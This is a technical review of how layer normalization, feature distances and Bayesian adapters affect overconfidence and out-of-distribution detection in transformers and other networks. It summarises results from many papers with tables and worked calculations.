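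BERT and CLIP have limits of other kinds. BERT's pooler ends in a hyperbolic tangent, so its output vector can't be longer than $\sqrt{768}$, the same 27.7 as before, though it can be much shorter. CLIP rescales image and text vectors to length 1 and multiplies their dot product by a learned number, which OpenAI capped at 100. Two captions' scores for an image can therefore differ by at most 200. But when the multiplier is 100, a difference of 0.07 in the dot product is enough for 99.9% confidence in a choice between two captions.

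Ye and colleagues blamed dot-product attention for the overconfidence of vision transformers. A transformer that normalizes before attention can be overconfident, but growth along a ray isn't the cause.

### Multiplying one column of a patient's record

No published experiment seems to have followed a large pretrained transformer along such a ray. The closest test used small models trained only on hospital tables. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) trained three networks to predict from intensive-care records whether a patient would die in hospital: a plain ReLU-type network, a residual network, and an FT-Transformer, which turns each column of the data into a token. It then multiplied one column by 10, 100 or 1,000, repeated this for 100 choices of column, and checked whether the networks' confidence could be used to distinguish the altered records from the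 originals. The table gives the AUROC for two collections of records, eICU and MIMIC-IV.

| Network | eICU, ×10 | eICU, ×100 | eICU, ×1,000 | MIMIC-IV, ×10 | MIMIC-IV, ×100 | MIMIC-IV, ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 | 0.457 | 0.317 | 0.218 |
| Residual | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.380 | 0.231 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.629 |

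The results in the first two rows match the theorem's prediction. As the scaling factor grew, these networks were more often more confident on the altered record than on a genuine one, and at a factor of 1,000 this happened in more than three quarters of comparisons. The residual network contained batch normalization, but after training this only multiplies and shifts by constants, so the network is still piecewise affine. The FT-Transformer's confidence instead separated altered records from genuine ones better as the factor grew. It was still no better than chance at a factor of 10, and at 1,000 a simple detector based on the local density of the training records did much better, with an AUROC of 0.905 on eICU.

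In a second, more direct test of confidence, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained the three architectures on points in a plane and mapped the entropy of their predictions over a wide area. The plain and residual networks grew more confident with distance from the training points, while the FT-Transformer grew more confident in some directions and less confident in others. The FT-Transformer's confidence would vary this way if it levelled off at a value that depended on direction.

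The paper credits attention, which lets the model consider relationships between columns. Normalization seems a more likely cause to me, but the comparison can't show which is responsible, because the FT-Transformer differs from the other networks in both. A plain network with layer normalization and no attention would have been the obvious control.

### One normalization layer in a plain network

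Two years later, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, ran that control and supplied a theory for it. The theory concerns infinitely wide networks that predict a number and train to convergence on squared error. Averaged over random starting weights, such a network makes the same predictions as the mean of a Gaussian process:

$$f(x_*) = \Theta(x_*, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,Y$$

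Here $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x, x')$ is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights, evaluated at $x$ and $x'$.

In a fully connected ReLU network without normalization, this kernel, $\Theta(x, x)$, grows without limit as the input $x$ moves away from the training data. Ziomek and colleagues proved that, for some finite training set, the average prediction also grows without limit. One layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps $\Theta(x, x)$ below a constant $C$, and the average prediction then stays bounded for every training set.

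The bound printed in the paper contains the square root of the largest target. This can't be right, because multiplying all targets by 100 multiplies the prediction by 100 and the printed bound by only 10. A standard argument gives a correct version,

$$|f(x_*)| \le \max|y|\,\sqrt{\frac{NC}{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta(X, X)$. The conclusion survives, but the limit is loose. With 1,000 examples, $C = 1$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, it is 316 times the largest target.

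This result depends on training. The paper also proves that a network with layer normalization can produce arbitrarily large outputs if we are free to choose any weights that minimise the training loss. This is consistent with the bound on the logit gap, which holds for one fixed set of weights. The architecture doesn't limit the size of the weights, so only an analysis of training can show that they stay moderate.

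An extension covers any architecture, including those with attention, that begins with a linear layer followed by a normalization. The usual vision transformer doesn't quite fit, because its residual stream carries the raw embedding past the first normalization. This bypass made the averaged readout without a final normalization grow without limit. The theorems also concern regression, and a bounded output doesn't guarantee suitably low confidence.

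In experiments with ordinary networks of two hidden layers, predictions from networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the training data in a straight line, while predictions from networks with it soon flattened out. Where the normalization was placed made little difference. In a more practical test, which used 45,730 descriptions of protein structures, the networks trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and then predicted a measure of structural deviation for larger ones. Every version with layer normalization explained 50% of the variance on the large proteins, compared with 31% for the network without it. On small proteins, all the networks explained 58% to 60%.

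Boundedness can't be the whole explanation, though. The comparison included XGBoost, which adds up decision trees. Trees give constant predictions beyond the training data, so XGBoost's output is also bounded, but it explained only 27% of the variance on large proteins.

In another test, networks estimated ages from photographs of faces, using features from a frozen image network. The training images had four ethnicity labels, and the test images had a fifth, "Others". The network with normalization before its first hidden layer did best, explaining 47% of the variance on the new group. The one with normalization before both hidden layers explained 42%, and the one without any did worst. Ziomek and colleagues don't claim that normalization solves extrapolation, since a stable prediction can still be wrong and some data do continue in a straight line.

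### Language models without the limit

An experiment on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of models, suggests that the limit on logits is relevant to language models, even though text can't be scaled along a ray. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard deviation in each normalization layer with a constant, one layer at a time, while fine-tuning the model on web text. All four sizes of GPT-2 still worked, with only slightly higher losses on similar text.

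The largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, had extremely high losses on a few passages from The Pile, a more varied collection. Its median loss there was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130.2, compared with the original's 2.44. Since 99.9% of the losses were below 49, the remaining 0.1% must have averaged more than 80,000. The model's vectors have 1,600 entries, so with a final normalization, a loss that large would require weight differences with a length of about 2,000.

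When Baroni and colleagues removed passages containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text, such as control characters, the failures disappeared and the mean loss was 2.40. Fine-tuning for just as long with normalization in place caused no such failures. Without the limit that normalization imposes, this language model was extremely overconfident on unfamiliar input. This happened in only one of the four models, so removing normalization makes such failures possible but not inevitable.

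### Neurons that turn confidence down

Models with normalization also learn to use it. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. These neurons write to directions of the residual stream that the output matrix maps to almost zero. The smallest GPT-2 has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

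Writing there makes the vector longer, and the final normalization then divides everything by a larger number. If the useful part of the vector has length $s$ and the neuron adds a perpendicular part of length $t$, all logits shrink by the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + t^2/s^2}}$$

(ignoring the normalization's bias). This acts as a temperature that the model sets separately for each token. With $t = 3s$, a lead of 6 shrinks to 1.9, and confidence in a choice between two tokens drops from 99.8% to 87%.

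Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B. To test one, they gave the smallest GPT-2 a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row. The model's predictions become very confident during the repetition. When they held the neuron at its average level from the first reading, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering confidence. On ordinary web text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss on correct predictions and prevented very large losses on confident mistakes. In the GPT-2 models without normalization, these neurons no longer have any effect, as expected.

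Other neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. When the 410-million-weight Pythia model is uncertain, its predictions tend to be closer to those frequencies, so they favour common tokens. The remedies for ReLU networks aim for equal probabilities instead.

These neurons are a concrete mechanism by which pretraining could supply uncertainty, and temperature scaling with a single constant can't reproduce it. But the model learned when to use this mechanism from its pretraining text. The experiments covered web text and repeated passages, so they don't show whether the neurons respond to text unlike anything in pretraining.

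### What normalization does to the remedies

The remedies for ReLU networks were built to counter the growth of logits as an input is scaled up, but a transformer's logits grow little. One remedy adds a separate ReLU network that detects unfamiliar images and doesn't depend on the classifier. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) forces all of this network's output weights to be negative. Its features grow along a ray, so its logit goes to minus infinity and the joint prediction approaches equal probabilities for all classes. The proof would therefore cover a vision transformer, although the experiments used convolutional networks. The guarantee has little to do with images near the training data. On its own, the separate network distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of only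 0.726.

Remedies that work on the classifier's own features work less well. The calculations from here on are original and assume gains of 1 and no bias. A last-layer Laplace approximation relies on the variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ growing as the features get longer. Normalized features always have length $\sqrt{d}$, so the variance depends only on their direction and can't exceed $d/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the prior precision.

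That can still be enough if the posterior variance in the relevant direction is large. With $d = 768$ and the gap at its limit of 27.7, a variance of 1 softens the gap to 1.6 and lowers the confidence to 83%. But if the training data have reduced the variance in that direction to 0.01, the softened gap is 13.8, and the confidence stays within one part in a million of 100%. An unfamiliar image gets the same variance as a typical training image if their final vectors point the same way, however far apart the two images are in pixel space.

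A posterior over adapters can help even less in a vision transformer that averages its patches. Far along the ray, the layers' contribution to the final vector vanishes, so the adapters inside those layers no longer affect the output and every draw from the posterior gives the same answer.

Kristiadi and colleagues added a variance term that grows with the cube of the distance, but it would be the same for every input if computed from normalized features. Rashid and colleagues proposed a "none of these" class whose logit is a weighted sum of squared features. With equal weights, this logit would also be the same for every input, because the squares of the normalized features sum to exactly $d$ whether the input is a training image, a photograph of something else or pure noise. Unequal weights let the logit vary, but only with the direction of the feature vector.

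A Gaussian-process output layer needs distance, and normalization limits that too. Two normalized vectors at an angle $\theta$ have a squared distance of $2d(1 - \cos\theta)$, which is at most $4d$. For a radial kernel with length scale $\ell$, this gives

$$k(u, u') = e^{-\|u - u'\|^2/2\ell^2} = e^{-d(1 - \cos\theta)/\ell^2}$$

With $\ell^2 = d$, a natural choice for vectors of this size, the kernel is 0.368 for vectors at right angles and reaches its minimum, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, for opposite ones. The proof that predictions return to the prior requires a kernel that decays to zero, so it no longer applies. Suppose several hundred training examples are all at right angles to one another and to a new input. Under the prior, part of the output is common to all inputs, and the training data can be used to estimate that part. The variance at the new input therefore falls to about 63% of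 its prior value, although the input resembles none of the examples.

A shorter length scale restores the fading but makes the layer very sensitive to small differences. On normalized vectors with 768 entries, the length scale of 2 that Liu and colleagues chose for BERT would give a kernel value of 0.15 for two vectors only eight degrees apart, so the layer might treat even close paraphrases as dissimilar. With a length scale between these extremes, a Gaussian-process layer can work well on a transformer, but only if unfamiliar inputs differ from the training examples in direction.

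## Whether distance between representations tracks unfamiliarity

A Gaussian-process output layer receives only the vector $h(x)$ that the encoder computes from the input $x$. If the encoder gives a familiar input $x$ and an unfamiliar input $x'$ the same vector, then $g(h(x)) = g(h(x'))$ for any output layer $g$, whatever its kernel or length scale. This failure is called feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as an encoder mapping unfamiliar inputs into the region of feature space that familiar inputs occupy.

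Fine-tuning may encourage feature collapse, in which an encoder represents unfamiliar inputs much like familiar ones. A classifier of film reviews only needs to detect whether the reviewer was pleased, and it can discard the rest. "The soup was wonderful" might then land among the positive film reviews. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks that classify two crescents of points equally well, although one of them has collapsed features.

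### A distance that allows for spread

The usual probe for collapse is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the nearest class of training examples. Let $\mu_c$ be the average vector of class $c$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the training vectors around their own class averages. The score, strictly a squared distance, is

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

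A deviation raises the score more in a direction in which the training examples vary little. Suppose there are two features and one class, centred at the origin, with a variance of 9 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the centre, but (3, 0) has a score of 9/9 = 1, which is typical of the class, while (0, 3) has a score of 9/0.25 = 36.

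The score requires estimating only averages and a covariance, so it can be computed for any encoder, frozen or fine-tuned. The variance in a last-layer Laplace approximation, $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, is a similar quadratic form, so features that make one unreliable will often make the other unreliable too.

### Intent classifiers: fine-tuning helps

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned the text encoders BERT and RoBERTa to recognise the intent of requests to a virtual assistant. RoBERTa's AUROC for detecting the out-of-scope queries in CLINC was 0.971 using confidence and 0.984 using the Mahalanobis distance. A detector that caught 95% of these queries also rejected 11.6% of the valid ones when it used confidence, and 6.8% when it used distance. Using distance instead of confidence also raised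 the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.998 on ROSTD, another collection of requests, and from 0.953 to 0.976 on SNIPS, where the unfamiliar requests came from intents held out of training.

These gains depended on the encoder. With a small convolutional network on SNIPS, distance did worse than confidence (0.871 against 0.937).

Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of the fine-tuned features. In RoBERTa, the averages of the 150 CLINC classes were almost exactly at right angles and had nearly equal lengths, and individual queries lay close to their class average. The familiar queries therefore occupied only about 150 directions of a much larger space. Unfamiliar queries deviated in the remaining directions, where dividing by a tiny variance magnifies any deviation. RoBERTa without fine-tuning showed no such pattern.

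Most of the remaining errors were on requests that closely resembled a known intent. For example, CLINC has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted requests to read one.

### Frozen encoders: fine-tuning hurts

Two years later, *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with RoBERTa-base. It compared the frozen encoder with the same encoder after ten passes of ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance and for the distance to the nearest training examples. 20 Newsgroups contains posts from discussion groups, and RTE contains sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia. IMDB and SST-2 both contain film reviews, and NewsCategory contains items from one news site.

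| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis, frozen | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest examples, frozen | Nearest examples, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.990 | 0.961 | 0.988 | 0.951 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.967 | 0.865 |
| Some NewsCategory classes | Other NewsCategory classes | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

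In the first three rows, the frozen encoder separated the two sources almost perfectly. Fine-tuning made the separation worse, and longer fine-tuning made it worse still. After one pass over IMDB, the classifier was right on 93.8% of reviews and the AUROC against SST-2 was 0.951. After ten passes, accuracy had risen only to 93.9%, while the AUROC had fallen to 0.893.

The result reverses in the last row, where the unfamiliar items came from the same site and differed only in their class. There, the frozen encoder's Mahalanobis distance was little better than chance. Angles between feature vectors help explain both findings. In the frozen encoder, the class averages of 20 Newsgroups were only 1.5 degrees apart, and single posts lay 4.3 degrees from their class average, so the collection formed one tight cluster. Texts from other sources fall outside this cluster, while posts from a new class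 fall inside it. Fine-tuning spread the class averages to about 90 degrees apart. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that texts from other sources then fall in the gaps between classes, where they are harder to detect.

The frozen features did contain some information about new classes, since the nearest-example distance scored 0.816 while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.550. A poor score from one distance therefore does not prove collapse.

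Leaving the encoder frozen can reduce classification accuracy. On 20 Newsgroups, training only the output layer gave 61% accuracy after 100 passes through the training data, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning after ten. Low-rank adapters could provide both a fine-tuned classifier and the original frozen encoder, because each input can be run a second time with the adapters switched off. This would help with new sources but not with new classes.

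### A new source or a new class

The high score for IMDB and SST-2, 0.996, deserves suspicion. Both datasets contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, so a classifier trained on one can sensibly judge the other, and the task gives no reason for lower confidence. IMDB reviews run to several paragraphs, while SST-2 examples are single sentences. That difference in length may be much of what the distance detected. Consistent with this, the lowest frozen score against 20 Newsgroups was for IMDB, which is also a collection of long texts.

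Distance in a frozen encoder seems to track where a text comes from, as reflected in its length, format and style, better than it tracks whether any known class fits the text. A weather chatbot has to detect queries that fit none of its classes, even though all its queries arrive through the same text box and look much alike.

In *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) reran a detector from *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021), which feeds Mahalanobis distances from BERT's layers to a one-class classifier and uses no class labels. Its AUROC was 0.968 when the familiar texts were SST film reviews and 0.977 on ROSTD, but only 0.775 on CLINC. Within 20 Newsgroups, it was 0.864 when the familiar posts were about computing, 0.758 for recreation and 0.670 for science.

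On CLINC, Podolskiy and colleagues had reached 0.973 with BERT-base and the same kind of distance. The largest of several differences between the two detectors is that one encoder had learned from 150 labelled intents. To tell those intents apart, it had to represent fine differences between short requests, and some of these differences also distinguish the out-of-scope requests. Fine-tuning may therefore help when unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in ways the encoder must represent to predict the labels, and hurt when they differ in ways it can ignore, which would reconcile the two papers.

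### Does contrastive training preserve distances?

Defenders of distance-based methods reply that ordinary fine-tuning was never meant to produce good distances, and that one should train for them. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, did so with RoBERTa-large. They added a second loss that compares pairs of examples in a batch. A pair from the same class, with vectors $h_i$ and $h_p$, contributes $\|h_i - h_p\|^2$. A pair from different classes, $h_i$ and $h_n$, contributes

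$$\max\bigl(0,\; \xi - \|h_i - h_n\|^2\bigr)$$

where $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two examples of the same class in the batch. If that is 4, two examples from different classes go on repelling each other until their squared distance exceeds 4.

They trained on four text datasets in turn and used text from other tasks as the unfamiliar inputs. In a harder test, they held one class out of the training data and used it as the unfamiliar input. TREC-10 contains questions grouped into six classes by type of answer. All scores are AUROCs.

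| Loss | Score | Text from other tasks | Held-out class, TREC-10 | Held-out class, 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Confidence | 0.941 | 0.737 | 0.764 |
| Usual | Mahalanobis | 0.985 | 0.755 | 0.772 |
| With margin | Confidence | 0.930 | 0.641 | 0.746 |
| With margin | Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.766 | 0.785 |

Distance worked much better than confidence on text from other tasks, and the margin loss removed two thirds of the remaining ranking errors. On a held-out class, distance beat confidence by less than two points under the usual loss, and the margin loss added about one more point. A more common contrastive loss, which compares cosine similarities, didn't help even on text from other tasks (0.983).

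This may be because the first term of the formula penalises *every* difference between two examples of the same class, including differences that could have helped detect a new class. TREC-10 has one class for questions that ask for a description, such as "What is NASA?", and another for abbreviations, such as "What does NASA stand for?" If the abbreviation class is missing from training, the loss rewards an encoder for ignoring variations in how people ask about NASA. Contrastive training keeps the known classes apart, but it doesn't preserve distances in general, and it shrinks distances within a class by design.

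Uppaal and colleagues report consistent results. Mahalanobis distance, computed on features taken just before the output layer, detected the held-out NewsCategory classes with an AUROC of 0.887 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.878 with a contrastive loss.

New classes are sometimes easier to detect than this. The AUROC of 0.976 on SNIPS was also for held-out intents, after ordinary fine-tuning. But SNIPS has only seven intents, mostly very different from one another, and the score dropped sharply when a held-out intent resembled one kept for training.

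### Does spectral normalization?

The other reply is to constrain the encoder to prevent collapse. SNGP tries to do this with spectral normalization, which is meant to bound the distance between two inputs' features above and below by multiples of the distance between the inputs.

The guarantee is only as useful as the distance between inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance can be difficult to choose for high-dimensional data, and choosing one for text is even harder. For example, CLINC has an intent for asking the assistant its age, and one of its out-of-scope queries asks the age of an actress. The two requests differ by a couple of words, so an encoder that preserved a distance based on wording would keep them close together. The detector of Podolskiy and colleagues did confuse them.

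*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that two-sided constraints reduced collapse in a small convolutional network, but that residual connections, which transformers already have, accounted for most of the reduction. It also found that keeping more of the input can even be harmful. When the architecture forced a classifier of handwritten digits to encode colour, which is irrelevant to that task, the classifier became worse at detecting coloured digits as unfamiliar.

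On CLINC, SNGP with BERT-base had an AUROC of 0.969. Plain BERT-base, fine-tuned without spectral normalization and scored with the Mahalanobis distance, had 0.973, a difference within the variation between runs. Ordinary fine-tuning had evidently not collapsed the features on this task, and the distance could recover information about unfamiliarity that the model's confidence missed. Spectral normalization wasn't needed to preserve that information, though it may still help a Gaussian-process layer use it, as it did in SNGP's own ablations.

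### Vision transformers and the length of features

The same distance works very unevenly on image models. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 ImageNet classifiers and traced much of the unevenness to the lengths of the feature vectors. The formula assumes that all classes have the same covariance, but in many models some classes have much longer and more widely spread vectors than others.

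Suppose that in some direction class A has a standard deviation of 1 and class B has a standard deviation of 3. If both classes have equally many examples, the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An unfamiliar image 4 units from A's centre in that direction has a squared distance of 16 by A's own variance, but only 16/5 = 3.2 by the shared variance. That distance would be unremarkable for a member of B, measured from B's centre.

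In the models where detection was poor, images with short vectors had small distances whether they were familiar or not. Black or single-coloured images produce weak activations and so short vectors, and the detector often accepted them as ordinary photographs. This is an awkward failure for a measure of unfamiliarity. (A final layer normalization doesn't prevent it, since the learned gains stretch the vectors unequally and averaging over patches shortens them when the patches disagree.)

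Müller and Hein's correction divides every feature vector by its length before computing averages, covariance and distances. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each score accepts, averaged over five collections, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. Lower is better.

| Model | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 43.4% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
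| SwinV2-L | 40.4% | 41.8% | 24.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 55.9% | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ViT-L, "augreg" training | 40.2% | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| Average of 44 models | 52.7% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

The first three models are vision transformers on which the original distance did poorly. In the two Swin models, its results were within two points of those for confidence. Rescaling improved results for all but three of the 44 models, and two of those three came from a training recipe ("augreg") that already produces vectors of well-behaved length. On simple synthetic images, SwinV2 failed 10 of 17 tests with the original distance and none with the rescaled one.

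The gap between distant and neighbouring classes remained with unit-length features. Using distance, SwinV2-B accepted 1.6% of the plant photographs from iNaturalist but 62.0% of the images in SSB-hard, a benchmark of classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's. A score computed from the logits alone accepted 47.8% of the SSB-hard images, so distance was clearly not the best choice on the hardest collection.

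Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, vary the amount of rescaling by replacing each vector $z$ with $z/\|z\|^\beta$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the vector unchanged, $\beta = 1$ gives it unit length, and $\beta = 0.5$ turns a length of 100 into 10. The best $\beta$ varied by model and dataset. Choosing it from the geometry of the familiar images alone usually worked better than fixing it at 0 or 1.

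They also found that a model's accuracy poorly predicts how well it detects unfamiliar images. Models whose accuracy differed by more than ten points often detected them equally well. For encoders not fine-tuned on ImageNet, the largest gains came from the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the familiar images. Some of these encoders then matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts. In one vision transformer, the directions with the least variance were the most useful for detection, as in RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC.

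### Hidden states of language models

A language model produces one vector per token, and a detector has to combine them. Averaging can collapse different inputs to the same point even if the encoder separated them. For example, a sequence with token vectors at 1 and −1 has the same average as one with both at 0. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes this failure of the Mahalanobis distance and replaces the plain average with a learned form of attention. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors models that control robots from images and instructions, instead computes a distance at each token position and keeps the largest. The effect of averaging depends on the data. Uppaal and colleagues found that averaging RoBERTa's token vectors gave almost the same results as using the first one alone.

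A distance can also rank inputs backwards, giving unfamiliar inputs smaller distances than familiar ones. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used nine numbers per text to summarise how the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, change from layer to layer. The familiar texts were ordinary messages, and the unfamiliar ones were toxic messages, spam or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

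Length was one source of error. On spam, a detector adapted from earlier work had an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. Few of the text-encoder results above include this check.

Even with lengths matched, distance had an AUROC of 0.444 for detecting hateful tweets, so they usually scored as *more* familiar than ordinary tweets. The features had not collapsed, because a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers. Results were similar for ironic tweets, at 0.435 for distance and 0.614 for a classifier.

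How widely each group is spread partly explains this result. A group's average squared distance from the familiar centre equals the squared distance between the two centres plus the group's spread, meaning its average squared distance from its own centre. Suppose ordinary tweets have a squared centre distance of 0.5 and a spread of 8.5, for an average of 9. Hateful tweets with a squared centre distance of 2 and a spread of 5 would average 7, although their centre is farther away. In Saghir's data, the hateful tweets did have a more distant centre and a smaller spread.

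Artificially giving both groups the same spread raised the AUROC for hateful tweets from 0.444 to 0.545. For spam, where the unfamiliar group was more widely spread, the same adjustment lowered it from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment can't be used as a fix because it requires knowing which messages are unfamiliar. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and nine summary numbers discard most of a hidden state, so a distance on the full vectors might behave differently. But someone with only familiar examples can't tell whether a given distance will rank the next unfamiliar group correctly, as it did for spam, or backwards, as it did for hateful tweets.

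## Whether Bayesian adapters lower confidence outside the fine-tuning data

A posterior over adapter weights lowers confidence on a question when adapters that fit the training data about equally well disagree about the answer, so it doesn't have to measure distance between representations. Unfamiliar questions should produce more disagreement, because the training data constrain their answers less.

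Yang and colleagues devised the test that most later papers reuse. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA and then gave it multiple-choice questions from other sources. They used the two ARC sets, which also contain school science, as a small shift and four subjects from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as a larger one. The MMLU questions are far from the fine-tuning data but probably not far from the pretraining data.

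| Questions | Accuracy, point estimate | Accuracy, Laplace-LoRA | ECE, point estimate | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, point estimate | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 78.9% | 16.1% | 6.4% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9% | 69.2% | 22.2% | 8.8% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 78.5% | 15.8% | 6.2% | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Computer science | 42.0% | 45.1% | 34.2% | 15.8% | 1.90 | 1.35 |
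| Engineering | 41.2% | 39.1% | 38.4% | 25.5% | 2.19 | 1.58 |
| Law | 37.4% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 2.12 | 1.74 |
| Health | 48.3% | 49.1% | 34.2% | 17.9% | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Laplace-LoRA had a lower calibration error than the point estimate on every dataset. Its error on ARC was close to its error on OpenBookQA, but on the MMLU subjects it was two and a half to four times as high. A model that gave each of four options a probability of 25% would have a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 1.39. Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than that on computer science, but a higher one on the other three MMLU subjects.

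A posterior over only the output layer's adapter hardly improved calibration on the MMLU subjects. Its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 30.3% to 39.7%, and on engineering it was slightly higher than the point estimate's.

### Estimating the average confidence

The tables in these papers don't give average confidence, but one can estimate it by adding the ECE to the accuracy. This sum is exact if the model is overconfident in every confidence bin, because the ECE is then the average confidence minus the accuracy, and it is an upper limit if the model is underconfident in some bins. On MMLU, where the errors are large, the models are probably overconfident in nearly every bin, so the estimate should be close.

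On computer science, the point estimate has an inferred confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 42%. Laplace-LoRA has an inferred confidence of 61% and an accuracy of 45%, so it reduces overconfidence from 34 percentage points to 16.

Because the model learned some computer science in pretraining, its confidence should be 45% if it gets 45% of the questions right. The remedies with the strongest guarantees for ReLU networks were instead designed to give equal probabilities far from the data, which would mean 25% here. Compared with that target, 61% is very high.

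Wang and colleagues' OpenBookQA test used college chemistry and physics as the larger shift. On physics, Llama-2-7B did little better than guessing, with accuracy between 28% and 33% for every method, so confidence that matched accuracy would also have been close to chance. The point estimate, BLoB with ten draws and Laplace-LoRA were all much too confident, with inferred confidence of 58%, 50% and 46% respectively.

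### Is confidence lower only where it should be?

In the results of Yang and colleagues, the point estimate, which uses no posterior, was already less confident on MMLU than on OpenBookQA. Its inferred confidence was 95% on OpenBookQA and averaged 78% on the four MMLU subjects. Laplace-LoRA's was 85% and 64%. The posterior therefore lowered confidence by 9.5 points on the familiar OpenBookQA questions and by 14.1 points on the unfamiliar MMLU questions.

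A fixed temperature would also produce roughly the extra 4.6 points, because it lowers a confidence of 78% by more than one of 95%. The extra points therefore may not be a response to unfamiliarity. As a rough check, suppose the model has its average confidence on every question and splits the remaining probability equally among the other three options. A temperature of 1.40 then reduces 94.8% to 85.3%, which matches Laplace-LoRA on OpenBookQA. The same temperature reduces 77.7% to 64.1%, close to Laplace-LoRA's inferred confidence of 63.6% on MMLU.

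The next table repeats this calculation for three other papers. The first Llama-2-7B block comes from Yang and colleagues and the second from Wang and colleagues. The Llama-3.2-3B block comes from Cong and colleagues, who used five MMLU subjects, and the Qwen2.5-7B block comes from Samplawski and colleagues, who used chemistry and physics. ECE and NLL are averages over the MMLU subjects. The last column gives the confidence on MMLU that a single temperature would produce if chosen to match the method's confidence on OpenBookQA.

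| Model | Method | ECE, MMLU | NLL, MMLU | Confidence, OpenBookQA | Confidence, MMLU | With one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Point estimate | 35.5% | 2.08 | 95% | 78% | |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 21.0% | 1.54 | 85% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama-2-7B | Point estimate | 25.7% | 1.61 | 94% | 60% | |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 12.3% | 1.36 | 91% | 50% | 56% |
| | BLoB, ten draws | 14.0% | 1.42 | 85% | 52% | 51% |
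| Llama-3.2-3B | Point estimate | 34.2% | 2.16 | 98% | 76% | |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 11.9% | 1.37 | 86% | 54% | 56% |
| | BLoB, ten draws | 12.0% | 1.29 | 86% | 52% | 56% |
| | IVON-LoRA, ten draws | 12.0% | 1.27 | 91% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Point estimate | 23.3% | 1.36 | 99% | 76% | |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 13.1% | 1.07 | 94% | 63% | 62% |
| | BLoB, ten draws | 16.6% | 1.16 | 94% | 71% | 62% |
| | ScalaBL, ten draws | 16.6% | 1.11 | 93% | 69% | 62% |

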